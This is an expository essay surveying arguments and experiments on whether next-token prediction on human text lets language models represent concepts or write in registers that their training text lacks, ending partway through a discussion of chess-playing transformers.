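# Whether Next-Token Prediction on Human Text Can Represent Concepts That Text Lacks

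## What it means for a concept or a register to be absent from the training text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it by next-token prediction, which means adjusting it to give a high probability to each next piece of text in a very large body of writing. People wrote most of that text, directly or indirectly, and researchers disagree about how far such a model can go beyond it. Some argue that it cannot form a concept, or write usefully in a register, that its training text lacks. Others answer that models already translate and write in forms of language that were absent from their training text. In this dispute, a concept is a distinction that a mind or model can apply to new cases and use in inference, whether or not it has a word for it. A register is a way of using language tied to a setting or purpose, such as legal prose or baby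 talk.

"Absent" and "represent" are both ambiguous in this dispute. "Absent" can describe a sequence of ten words that nobody happened to type, or an idea that no arrangement of existing words would convey. A model can also represent something in one sense but not in another. Distinguishing these senses requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### From prompt to next token

A model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary, where each token is a word, a word fragment or a character. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, have 250,624 tokens.

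Given a prompt, the model first turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, which starts out the same wherever that token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, each layer updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of information from earlier positions, an operation that researchers call attention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute one score $z$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

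$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and −2. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

Before training, the weights that determine a model's computations are random, and so are its predictions. *Modelling Language* (Grindrod, 2024) describes the loop used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training: the model predicts a piece of the text, and the training algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so confident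 mistakes produce large errors. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. After pretraining, developers normally train a model further on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own outputs and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The network outputs only a set of probabilities. To get text, a separate procedure draws one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the three tokens above would get 98%, 2% and less than 0.01%. At zero, the procedure always takes the top token. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens, either by keeping a fixed number of the most likely ones (top-k) or by keeping the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p).

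To explain what the probabilities mean, Wolfram (2023) imagines searching billions of pages for every occurrence of the words "The best thing about AI is its ability to" and counting which word follows. In Wolfram's account, ChatGPT does something like this, except that it matches text by something like meaning rather than exact wording. The method depends on this difference because most prompts of any substantial length occur nowhere in the training text.

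### What the training text holds

No language model in use is trained only on human speech, though people sometimes describe them that way. As Millière and Buckner point out, speech itself is mostly missing, because the models learn from text and code, and a transcript keeps the words but loses the intonation. The text also includes a great deal that nobody would say aloud.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, breaks down a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens by source. Web pages make up 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, and code from GitHub 6.89%. Web pages of mathematics make up 2.56%, and research papers in LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use to typeset formulas, make up 0.86%. The developers chose the LaTeX papers mainly because they keep the original notation. Wikipedia and its textbooks make up 0.04%. The sources behind *K2-Horizon* include chat logs,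 court documents, patents, the proceedings of the European Parliament, and text in 17 languages.

Other language models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens used to pretrain the K2-Horizon models. These synthetic tokens include worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems, and the developers say they were meant to add material that is scarce or absent in natural text. The models that generated them had learned from human text, so this example doesn't by itself settle whether prediction on human text can represent concepts that the text lacks. It does mean that "absent from what people have written" and "absent from the training text" are now different claims.

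Developers also create absences when they filter the training text. The pipeline behind *Olmo 3* removed 84.6% of the 252.6 billion web documents it started with, including pages in languages other than English, very short pages, and pages with too many symbols or too few letters. Such filters tend to remove unusual ways of writing.

### Strings that nobody wrote

The absence of a particular string of tokens is trivial, because almost all possible strings of even ten tokens are absent from any training text. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 50,257<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>47</sup>, such strings. A corpus of 22 trillion tokens contains at most 22 trillion of them, one starting at each token, which is less than one in 10<sup>33</sup>.

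Almost all of those possible strings are gibberish, so sensible text is a fairer comparison. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens. They found that 98% of the ten-token strings in Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected did not occur in it. For text from Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, the figure was 93%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowered it to 71%. Many of the long copied passages were software licences and boilerplate code. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that most strings of five or more words from smaller, older models were also new.

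Language models regularly write strings that do not appear in their training text, though somewhat less often than people do. Grindrod objects to the view that a language model is merely a model of its corpus, arguing that developers would consider a model that could only repeat its corpus a failure. Such a model would be overfitted, meaning that it fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything else, and developers take specific measures to prevent this.

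This gives the optimist little support, because a new string can closely resemble thousands of familiar ones. Statisticians call prediction within the range that the data cover well interpolation, and prediction outside it extrapolation. A sceptic can accept that models interpolate to new sentences and still doubt that they extrapolate. Anyone arguing about what models can do with absent material therefore has to say what is absent besides the string.

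### Four kinds of absence

The mildest case is a missing word for a known concept. If someone deleted every use of "aunt" from a corpus, the text would still describe parents and sisters. The phrase "a parent's sister" would pick out the right people, and a new word for them would abbreviate that phrase. A reader could use the new word after seeing its definition once.

A corpus can also lack a combination of concepts that it contains separately. It may mention lighthouses and chess but never a lighthouse whose keepers signal chess moves to passing ships. Researchers study the grammatical version of this with artificial training sets, in work that Millière and Buckner review. In one design, a word appears only as the subject of sentences during training and then as an object in the test. Standard transformers handled this almost perfectly, but they did far worse when the test required a new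 structure, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced part of that failure to quirks in the test's notation.

A register can be missing from the training text even when every concept it expresses is present. A corpus without the radio phrases of air traffic control would still contain plenty of text about runways, altitudes, wind and pilots, but it would have no examples of the fixed order and clipped wording controllers use to give a clearance. Someone could describe those conventions in ordinary prose, but that leaves open whether a model could follow the description without having seen samples.

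The hardest case is a concept that nobody can define from the concepts present in the text. For example, suppose a text about the integers states only which of two numbers is larger. Adding one to every number in the text keeps every statement true, because the order does not change. If addition could be defined using only "larger than", true sums would also stay true after this shift. But 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 3 + 4 = 6, which is false, so addition cannot be defined this way.

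Outside mathematics, it is much less clear which concepts cannot be defined from those in a text. Electric charge seems to be one if the text mentions only shape, weight and motion, but one could try to define charge by its effects on the motion of bodies, which would make it an elaborate combination of known concepts. People disagree about how much a definition may rely on effects. A concept that cannot be defined from known ones may still be learnable, as when children learn addition from examples without a definition in terms of order.

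Searching for a name is not enough to establish any of these absences. Radford and colleagues found translations between French and English scattered through their corpus of web pages, often in passing remarks, including a quoted complaint that the word "perfume" sounds better in French. A corpus can contain thousands of such examples of a skill without a single document about it.

### Three meanings of "represent"

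In the weakest sense, a model represents a text if it gives that text a probability above zero. Researchers call the set of all such texts the model's support. The exponential in softmax is positive for every score, so every token gets some probability, and so does every string of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary can spell out any sequence of characters byte by byte, so the model can assign a probability to any string in Unicode, the standard character set for the world's scripts, as Radford and colleagues state. Apart from rounding errors and length limits, the support of such a model includes every text that anyone could type. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. If it spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, it would give each ten-token string a chance of about one in 10<sup>47</sup>.

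It therefore means little that a text is possible in this sense, and cutting off the tail during sampling can make it impossible. *K2-Horizon* describes synthetic text as a way to expand a model's "support", which must here mean, more loosely, the texts that the model has a realistic chance of producing. Formal results are needed to show how training moves probability towards or away from unseen texts.

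A stronger sense of representation concerns the model's internal states. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any internal activity that correlates with the input, and philosophers have complained that this makes the word nearly empty. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes in conditions; and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and which inks the printer had in stock. A traveller uses the map to navigate the streets but does nothing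 that depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

These conditions can be tested experimentally. Millière and Buckner set out the procedure for a simple case, whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's internal activity, and test it on sentences it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model might not use it. The researchers therefore erase the information and see whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. A genuine representation must also be capable of being wrong, so they examine the model's mistakes. When the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they check whether the probe reads "plural" at that moment and whether pushing the activity towards "singular" corrects the verb.

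Passing such tests is not enough for having a concept, and Yetman explicitly leaves open whether the representations inside language models are concepts. To be a concept, the internal state would also have to apply to new cases and be used in inference.

The most demanding sense is practical and requires the model to use the concept or register to produce something useful. Meeting the other two senses does not guarantee this. A network with random weights has all typed language in its support but produces noise, and a model could track the rules of an unfamiliar language well enough to notice violations while still writing it badly. In principle, a model could also produce useful output without representing the concept. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Its answers would be useful, but nothing inside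 it would deserve to be called a concept.

### When an unfamiliar register is useful

Readers can judge whether writing in a familiar register is good, but an unfamiliar register may have no native readers, and invented gibberish can look as convincing as the real thing. Any test of whether such a register is useful must therefore be one that gibberish fails, and there are two reasonable candidates.

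One test is to have a reader translate the text back, using the rules of the register but without having seen the original message, and to compare what the reader recovers with what the writer set out to express. Recovery may be partial, as when a reader recovers the main events but loses the tenses. It helps if the reader is not the model that wrote the text, because a model might reproduce its own errors in both directions. Recovery shows only that the content survived, not that the register added a concept. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet translates back perfectly but adds no concept.

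The other is usefulness for a task. A program in an unfamiliar notation should run and give the right output, and a description in an invented language should let a listener pick the right object out of a row of similar ones. The writing doesn't have to seem natural to anyone, but the task does have to depend on the unfamiliar part. If the listener could choose correctly from a few stray English words in the description, success is not evidence that the new register works.

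## The case that a model trained on human text stays within it

The simplest version of the sceptical case concerns registers. Let R be a way of writing that nobody has ever used. The argument then has four steps:

1. A language model learns only from its training text.
2. That text contains nothing written in R.
3. Training therefore never rewards correct use of R.
4. So when someone asks for R, the model will produce noise or fall back into a human style. (This is the step in dispute.)

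"Rewards" here means that correct use lowers the prediction error. Pretraining measures that error only on text that exists, so it never corrects a sentence in R. However, the model also reads its prompt, which may describe R.

The conclusion also requires that training on everything else gives the model no useful ability in R. This isn't obvious, because the same weights produce all of the model's output. Training that improves the model's predictions of telegrams and recipes also changes what it would write in a register with the clipped wording of telegrams and the fixed order of recipes, and that change could help or hurt.

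A model may have trouble staying out of ordinary English partly because its output becomes part of its input, so one lapse makes the next more likely. Even without that effect, a model with a 2% chance of lapsing at each token would get through a 100-token passage without a lapse only 13% of the time. Models also tend to return to familiar material when nothing prevents it. *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting in which 25 jokes made up more than 90% of the 1,008 that ChatGPT produced. But the study used an early ChatGPT, and repeating stock jokes doesn't show what a model does when a prompt sets out the rules of an unfamiliar form.

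### Thinking in the terms of one's age

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make a similar argument about whole ways of thinking. They imagine training an agent on the thoughts and expert answers of a past age. An agent from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, one from 1,000 years ago by God, one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics and one from 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent without such contact with the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

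Silver and Sutton are criticizing imitation, not machine learning in general. They point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error against a proof checker. They also think that human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that a system learning from experience could discover better ones. So they expect machines to use forms of language that no person has written, but not by copying people. Silver restated the view in an April 2026 WIRED interview, which the essay *The Shape of the Ask* discusses.

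Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a shorter example from Adam Mastroianni, who writes the newsletter *Experimental History*. If someone in ancient Greece had given a very clever AI all of human knowledge and asked it how to land on the moon, he says, it would have answered that this is impossible because the moon is a god.

Some Greeks thought otherwise. In the fifth century BC Anaxagoras taught that the moon was made of earth, and in the second century AD Lucian wrote a comic story, in Greek, about a ship that a whirlwind carries to the moon. A model trained on such texts might still give the pious answer first, because more of the text supported it, but it would have material for a different one. A model's default answer is therefore weak evidence about what else it can represent. The more serious gap is that no Greek text contained a law of gravitation or the chemistry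 of rocket fuel, so the model would have to produce those itself.

Popular Science makes the stronger claim that language models cannot output text about breakthroughs that have yet to happen, and could at best repeat or synthesise researchers' predictions. Synthesis is a large exception, since some breakthroughs are syntheses of existing ideas.

The experiments that Silver and Sutton emphasise help people decide whether to keep a hypothesis. Somebody has to think of the hypothesis first, so running an experiment is different from forming a concept.

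### The leap to new axioms

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, discusses where such hypotheses come from. It argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity from the knowledge available to Einstein.

The argument uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of inference into three types, which he illustrated with beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white and these beans are from that bag, then these beans are white. Induction infers the rule from cases, as when someone draws handful after handful of white beans from a bag and concludes that all the beans in it are white. Abduction infers an explanation, as when someone finds white beans on a table near a bag of white beans and supposes that they came from the bag. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to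 explain a surprising result as abduction, and general relativity required this kind of abduction.

In Zahavy's view, language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, a model could plausibly derive the theory. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they had nearly the right equations but rejected them because of a false assumption about static gravitational fields. An AI searching the physics literature might also notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time. But according to Zahavy, it could not come up with the assumptions that resolve the conflict.

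Induction could not have supplied the concepts of curved space and time because Newton's theory made almost no errors to learn from. The theory uses mass in two roles, as a body's resistance to acceleration and as the quantity that gravity acts on. Newton had confirmed with pendulums that the two masses were equal to within about one part in a thousand, and Eötvös later improved this to one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than the theory predicted. Astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy suspects that a system trained to reduce prediction error would sooner have added a Vulcan than curved space and time.

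Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, gives a mathematical model of learning in which this difficulty is explicit. Each concept is a direction in space, and each observation $u$ is a vector. The learner can express part of the observation with its current concepts and is left with a remainder, $r(u)$. In a simple version of the model, the learner tries to minimise

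$$L = \sum_u \lVert r(u) \rVert^2 + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of independent concepts and $\lambda$ is the price of adding one. Suppose the learner has only the concept (1, 0) and observes (3, 4) and (1, 2). The remainders have lengths 4 and 2, so a second concept, (0, 1), would remove 16 + 4 = 20 units of error. The learner adds it only if $\lambda$ is below 20. In these terms, the errors of Newton's theory were too small to pay for a new concept.

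Imagination can help this learner only by adding to the remainders. For example, if the threshold for adding a new concept is 10 units of error, an observation that leaves 4 units won't justify one. But if the learner imagines the same observation twice more, the total rises to 12, which is enough. This is odd because replaying an observation adds no evidence. Amornbunchornvej doesn't claim that language models work this way, so the theorem cannot establish a limit on them.

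People who see discovery as a kind of data compression can reply to Zahavy that Newton's theory treats the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a coincidence. A theory that explains the equality can be stated more briefly, even if both theories predict the same observations. Zahavy answers that this simplicity is often visible only afterwards, because Einstein worked through more complicated mathematics and several wrong equations to reach it. That is a reason to think the search is hard, but it doesn't show that a learner looking for simpler theories could never complete it.

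Predicting text also differs from predicting planets. Before 1907, physicists wrote about their dissatisfaction with forces acting at a distance, and a language model's error on that writing would have been far from zero. Reducing the error would have made the model better at writing what those physicists wrote, which was not general relativity. So for a language model, the shortage of astronomical anomalies seems to matter less than being rewarded in training for matching existing text.

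Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that, locally, acceleration and a uniform gravitational field are equivalent. On Zahavy's reading, Einstein made this leap by simulating a physical sensation, and language models have no sensations to simulate. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a world model, a program that simulates an environment in which an agent can act. Watching a video of an elevator wouldn't be enough, because the agent must be able to intervene, for example by cutting the cable.

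This is the weakest part of the paper. It relies on one discovery and Einstein's recollections of it, including a remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Zahavy also mentions leaps that didn't begin with a bodily sensation. Kepler's, for example, began with a Neoplatonic belief in the centrality of the Sun, which he could put into words. The proposal covers only the physical sciences, and Zahavy allows that mathematics may need a different kind of simulation.

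The argument depends on whether written descriptions of falling and of feeling heavy, which were plentiful in 1907, could substitute for the sensations. The paper has no experiment on this, though researchers have proposed testing whether a model trained only on earlier text could arrive at relativity. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) presents a test of abduction called Elenchos and describes language models' capacity for abduction as still poorly understood.

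### Whether any learner can acquire a new basic concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a more general limit, which would apply to people as well as machines. The blog post *fodor on concepts* (2013) retells his example of a person learning an invented word, "miv". The person sorts cards into miv and not miv, and gets a cookie for a right answer and a bolt of lightning for a wrong one. To learn the word, the person has to guess what makes a card miv, perhaps that it is red and round. Nobody can make that guess without already having the concepts of red and round, so the rewards and punishments can only help the person choose between guesses made from concepts they already have.

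Carey (2014) lays out the full argument in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, following a version by the philosopher Georges Rey. All learning consists of testing hypotheses. A learner can form hypotheses about a new concept only by combining concepts it already has. But most concepts with a simple word of their own, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts. So nobody can learn them, and they must be innate.

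If the argument is sound, it limits children as much as it limits language models. A sceptic about models would have to add that people are born with a rich stock of concepts and that a network with random weights lacks one. Fodor thought people's innate stock was enormous. But training plainly gives a network distinctions it could not use before, such as the one between singular and plural subjects. Either this isn't learning in Fodor's sense, or one of the premises is false.

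Carey, a developmental psychologist, rejects the first two premises. Young indigo buntings, which migrate by the stars, learn which part of the night sky is north by watching which point it rotates around. When experimenters made a planetarium sky rotate around a different point, the birds later took that point as north. They learn this without choosing between hypotheses or combining earlier representations. Carey thinks people acquire some concepts almost as directly, as when someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time stores a concept of "the same kind of animal as that" without being able to define it.

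Harder concepts need a slower process, which Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, calls Quinian bootstrapping after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It begins with placeholders, symbols whose only meaning comes from their relations to other symbols. A two-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four" knowing only the order of the words, like a reader of a text that states only which numbers are larger. Over the next year or so, the child connects "one", "two", "three" and then "four" with sets of that many things. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one thing to the set, and concludes that this holds for every word on the list. The child then knows what "seven" means without ever having defined it in terms of earlier concepts.

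The same process can work with a formula. Many schoolchildren have a single idea of heaviness that mixes weight with density, and they say a grain of rice weighs nothing. For them, the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" is at first only a pattern of words. In a teaching programme that Carey describes, they learn that 50 grains of rice have a measurable weight, which contradicts their claim that one grain weighs nothing. They also use drawings of boxes containing dots, in which the boxes represent volume, the dots weight, and the number of dots per box density. By moving back and forth between the drawings and real objects, they gradually separate the two concepts. Scientists do something similar when they coin a term before they understand it. Kepler introduced *vis motrix* as a name for whatever the Sun emitted that moved the planets, then worked out its properties by analogy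 with light and magnetism. The resulting concept was a precursor of Newton's gravity.

This account supports both sides of the dispute about language models. Text is full of placeholders, since every word in it is related to other words, and a model learns many of those relations. But a child learning to count also needs sets of objects to match with the list, and a model needs something that serves the same purpose. Much of what Kepler used for this was already in writing, including what people knew about light and magnetism, so a language model might have had it too. The two-year-old relied on perception, and it is less clear that descriptions of small sets of things could replace that.

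In *Innate and Learned* (2014), Rey objects that bootstrapping can bring a concept into use only if the learner's mind could already express it. Carey responds that, in this sense, everyone possesses from birth every concept they will ever have, which is true but uninformative. Similarly, a neural network's design fixes which computations it could perform under some setting of its weights, so in Rey's sense it possesses, before training, every concept that any training could give it. This doesn't settle the disagreement between sceptics and optimists about language models, which is over which concepts human text can bring into use.

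### What "stochastic parrot" means

Many people express the sceptical view by calling language models stochastic parrots. Read strongly, the phrase means that a model stores pieces of its training text and shuffles them according to their frequencies, so its output can contain nothing that was not in that text.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which makes a different claim. The paper describes a language model as a system that joins word sequences of the sort it has seen, using probabilities of how they combine and without reference to meaning. A system could fit this description and still write sentences that nobody had written before, but on the paper's view it would not mean anything by them. Much of the paper concerns the risks of building ever larger models, including energy use, biased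 and poorly documented training data, and readers who mistake fluent text for the words of someone who means them.

The image of joining sequences together suggests the strong reading, that models only shuffle stored text, and some later writers have moved towards it. Birhane and McGann, for example, cite the paper for the view that models mainly memorise patterns in their training data. This is still a weaker claim than saying that models memorise passages, because a pattern such as a grammatical rule applies to new sentences. Experiments with invented grammars can test the strong reading, but they provide much less evidence about whether models mean anything by what they write.

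### New registers and social life

Birhane and McGann base their main argument on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that treats language as an activity of living bodies dealing with one another. They think enthusiasts for language models wrongly assume that a language is a complete and stable thing and that data can capture all of it. Much of what people do with language, such as pausing or pointedly leaving something unsaid, never reaches a text. Unlike language models, people also have something at stake when they talk, including their standing with others.

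Their main example is algospeak, a register that social media users invented to get around automated moderation. Filters may remove or hide posts about death or sex, so users write "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for "sex workers" and "leg booty" for "LGBT". People badly wanted to keep discussing these subjects, and algospeak worked because their readers shared enough experience to guess the new meanings. Birhane and McGann cite an estimate that English speakers coin around 10,000 words a day, most of them short-lived. If that is even roughly right, any fixed training corpus lacks some of the language people use now.

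Birhane and McGann accept that a model can adopt a new word when a prompt introduces it, and that the right prompts might get it to swap words as algospeak does. They deny that it can effectively invent such words, arguing that it has no urgent need to say anything. This matters for the register argument because, if a model can pick up an unfamiliar word from its prompt, it is not limited to noise and familiar prose, at least for single words.

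The enactivist case is more convincing as an explanation of why people create registers than as a reason to think a model couldn't write a new one if asked. A person who wants to avoid a filter already has the motive and could ask the model for candidate words. Those words would become a register only if other people used them, but the same is true of words that a person invents.

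## The case that predicting human text can carry a model beyond it

Sceptics mostly treat prediction as imitation, so that a perfect predictor would at best match the people who wrote its training text. Optimists have three separate replies. Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A model that learns what produced a text may be able to apply that knowledge to new cases. And because a model learns from millions of writers, it can combine what they know and average out their mistakes.

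### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Suppose one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the smaller prime always comes first, it must be one of the 24 primes below 93, roughly the square root of 8633. A model that spreads its probability evenly over those 24 has a logarithmic loss, the error measure used in pretraining, of 3.2, while a model that can factor the number has a loss close to zero.

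Many ordinary texts are harder to predict than to write. Researchers write a paper's results section after running the experiment, and a reporter writes about an event after it has happened, but a model has to predict the result or the event from the words before it. A person can spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing a lot about that person. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting the internet's text is harder than being a human, so human ability doesn't limit what training rewards.

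This bears on missing concepts because a distinction that no writer drew can still affect what people wrote. If doctors in an earlier century gave one name to two diseases, their case notes would still record that some patients recovered within a week and others died, and perhaps that those who died had complained of thirst from the first day. A model that separated the two diseases would predict how each case ended better than the doctors could, and training would reward the better predictions.

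There is evidence that training makes models better than people at predicting text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web, 18,530 guesses in all. They were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. A model less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3 also beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored about the same as everyone else.

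The gap between models and people shrank considerably on tokens that are whole words, so some of it may come from people's unfamiliarity with word fragments. A model can also predict better than people without having concepts they lack. Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that models may benefit from knowing how common rare names are, which can be learned by reading a lot.

### Whether training reaches the harder target

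Training a model on a hard target doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't factor large numbers, and critics in the comments on the post add that the lowest possible error on a task is a poor guide to the error a particular system will achieve. One commenter draws a comparison with the signals from a person's retina, which nobody could predict perfectly but which people predict well enough to get around. Defenders answer that Yudkowsky meant only that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That narrower claim seems right, but it doesn't show how far any actual model will get.

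Part of the difficulty is that training changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to reduce the error. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of passwords or other text, each preceded by its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Half of a method for reversing a hash probably gives no better guesses than no method, so training would have no partial improvement to build on. The two diseases are a more promising case, because separating them even roughly would improve some predictions.

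Training can also fail on easy tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave models a map on which several separate paths lead out from a central point, and asked for the path to a given goal. The answer is easy to find by working backwards from the goal. During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each step, and after the first step there is only one way onward. It can therefore get almost every token right by looking up the next link. Only the first step requires choosing between paths, and once the model relies on the shortcut, training gives it too little information to learn that choice.

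A model that had learned only this shortcut would have to guess the first step, so with five paths it would be right one time in five. Both a transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed on new maps of the same kind. Training the models to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings. A next-token predictor can solve the task, so the models failed to learn a solution that such a model could represent.

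### Inferring a fact that no document states

Yudkowsky repeats a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that text is the shadow of the processes that caused it, and that learning to predict text means learning to predict those processes. If that is right, a model should be able to use what it has learned in conditions that its training text never describes. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on the kind of induction language models perform, similarly holds that models infer causal and definitional relationships from text and use them to write meaningful sequences that the text does not contain. It adds that these relationships match the world only if developers choose the training text well.

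Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could infer a fact that no training document stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means they trained the finished model further on a small specialised dataset. The documents gave distances and directions between familiar cities and a place called, for example, "City 50337". That place was Paris, but no document said so. One might say only that it was 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually determines which point is correct. The researchers used five hidden cities, added noise to the distances, and left out every known city within 2,000 km, since a close neighbour would have revealed the answer.

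They then asked the models what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no room to write out any reasoning. The models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. The models could also use the answer. When asked which food was common there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases like this, where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning but none of the steps appear in its prompt or output. Some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to store many separate facts.

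Another task used 19 simple arithmetic functions with random names. Each training example gave one input and one output, such as 19 and 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. The models could then write definitions of most of the simpler functions. They could also work out an input from an output, which no training example had asked for. Models can infer hidden facts about writers too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that other training data had shown to be reliable.

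Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This worked less well on every task, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden facts during training and weren't just recalling examples when questioned. But the ability was unreliable. The models did worse on more complicated functions, and they did badly, though better than chance, when the examples came from two functions without names. They were also worse at predicting distances from the hidden cities to places less than 2,000 km away, the range that the researchers had left out of the training examples. So a model that could name Paris did not always apply what it had learned under new conditions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

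The main objection is that the models already had words for everything they inferred. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how such fine-tuning changes a model internally. They repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and trained a small add-on to a single layer. The vectors the add-on produced at different tokens almost all lay along one line, so the fine-tuning did little more than add the same vector each time. When they trained one such vector directly and added it wherever the made-up name occurred, the model answered the test questions at least as well as it did after fine-tuning.

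Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the city or the function, and that the added vector pushes its activity towards that representation. They offer this only as a loose hypothesis, and some of their results fit it poorly. Training found vectors very different from the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activity on "London" and on the made-up name for London. Repeating the training also produced vectors very different from one another.

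Even so, GPT-3.5 could discuss Paris before fine-tuning. It could also learn functions such as $x + 883$, which its pretraining text may never have mentioned, but it could already represent addition and the number 883. In both cases, fine-tuning attached a new name to something the model could already express. To show that a model can form a concept, researchers would have to keep that concept out of pretraining as well.

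### Better chess than the players

Chess gives a clearer test of whether a model can outperform the people it learned from, because players have ratings. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained three small transformers to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models were given neither a board nor the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength.

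At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the rating given for the 1000-cap model is closer to 1450 elsewhere in the paper. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed that cap.

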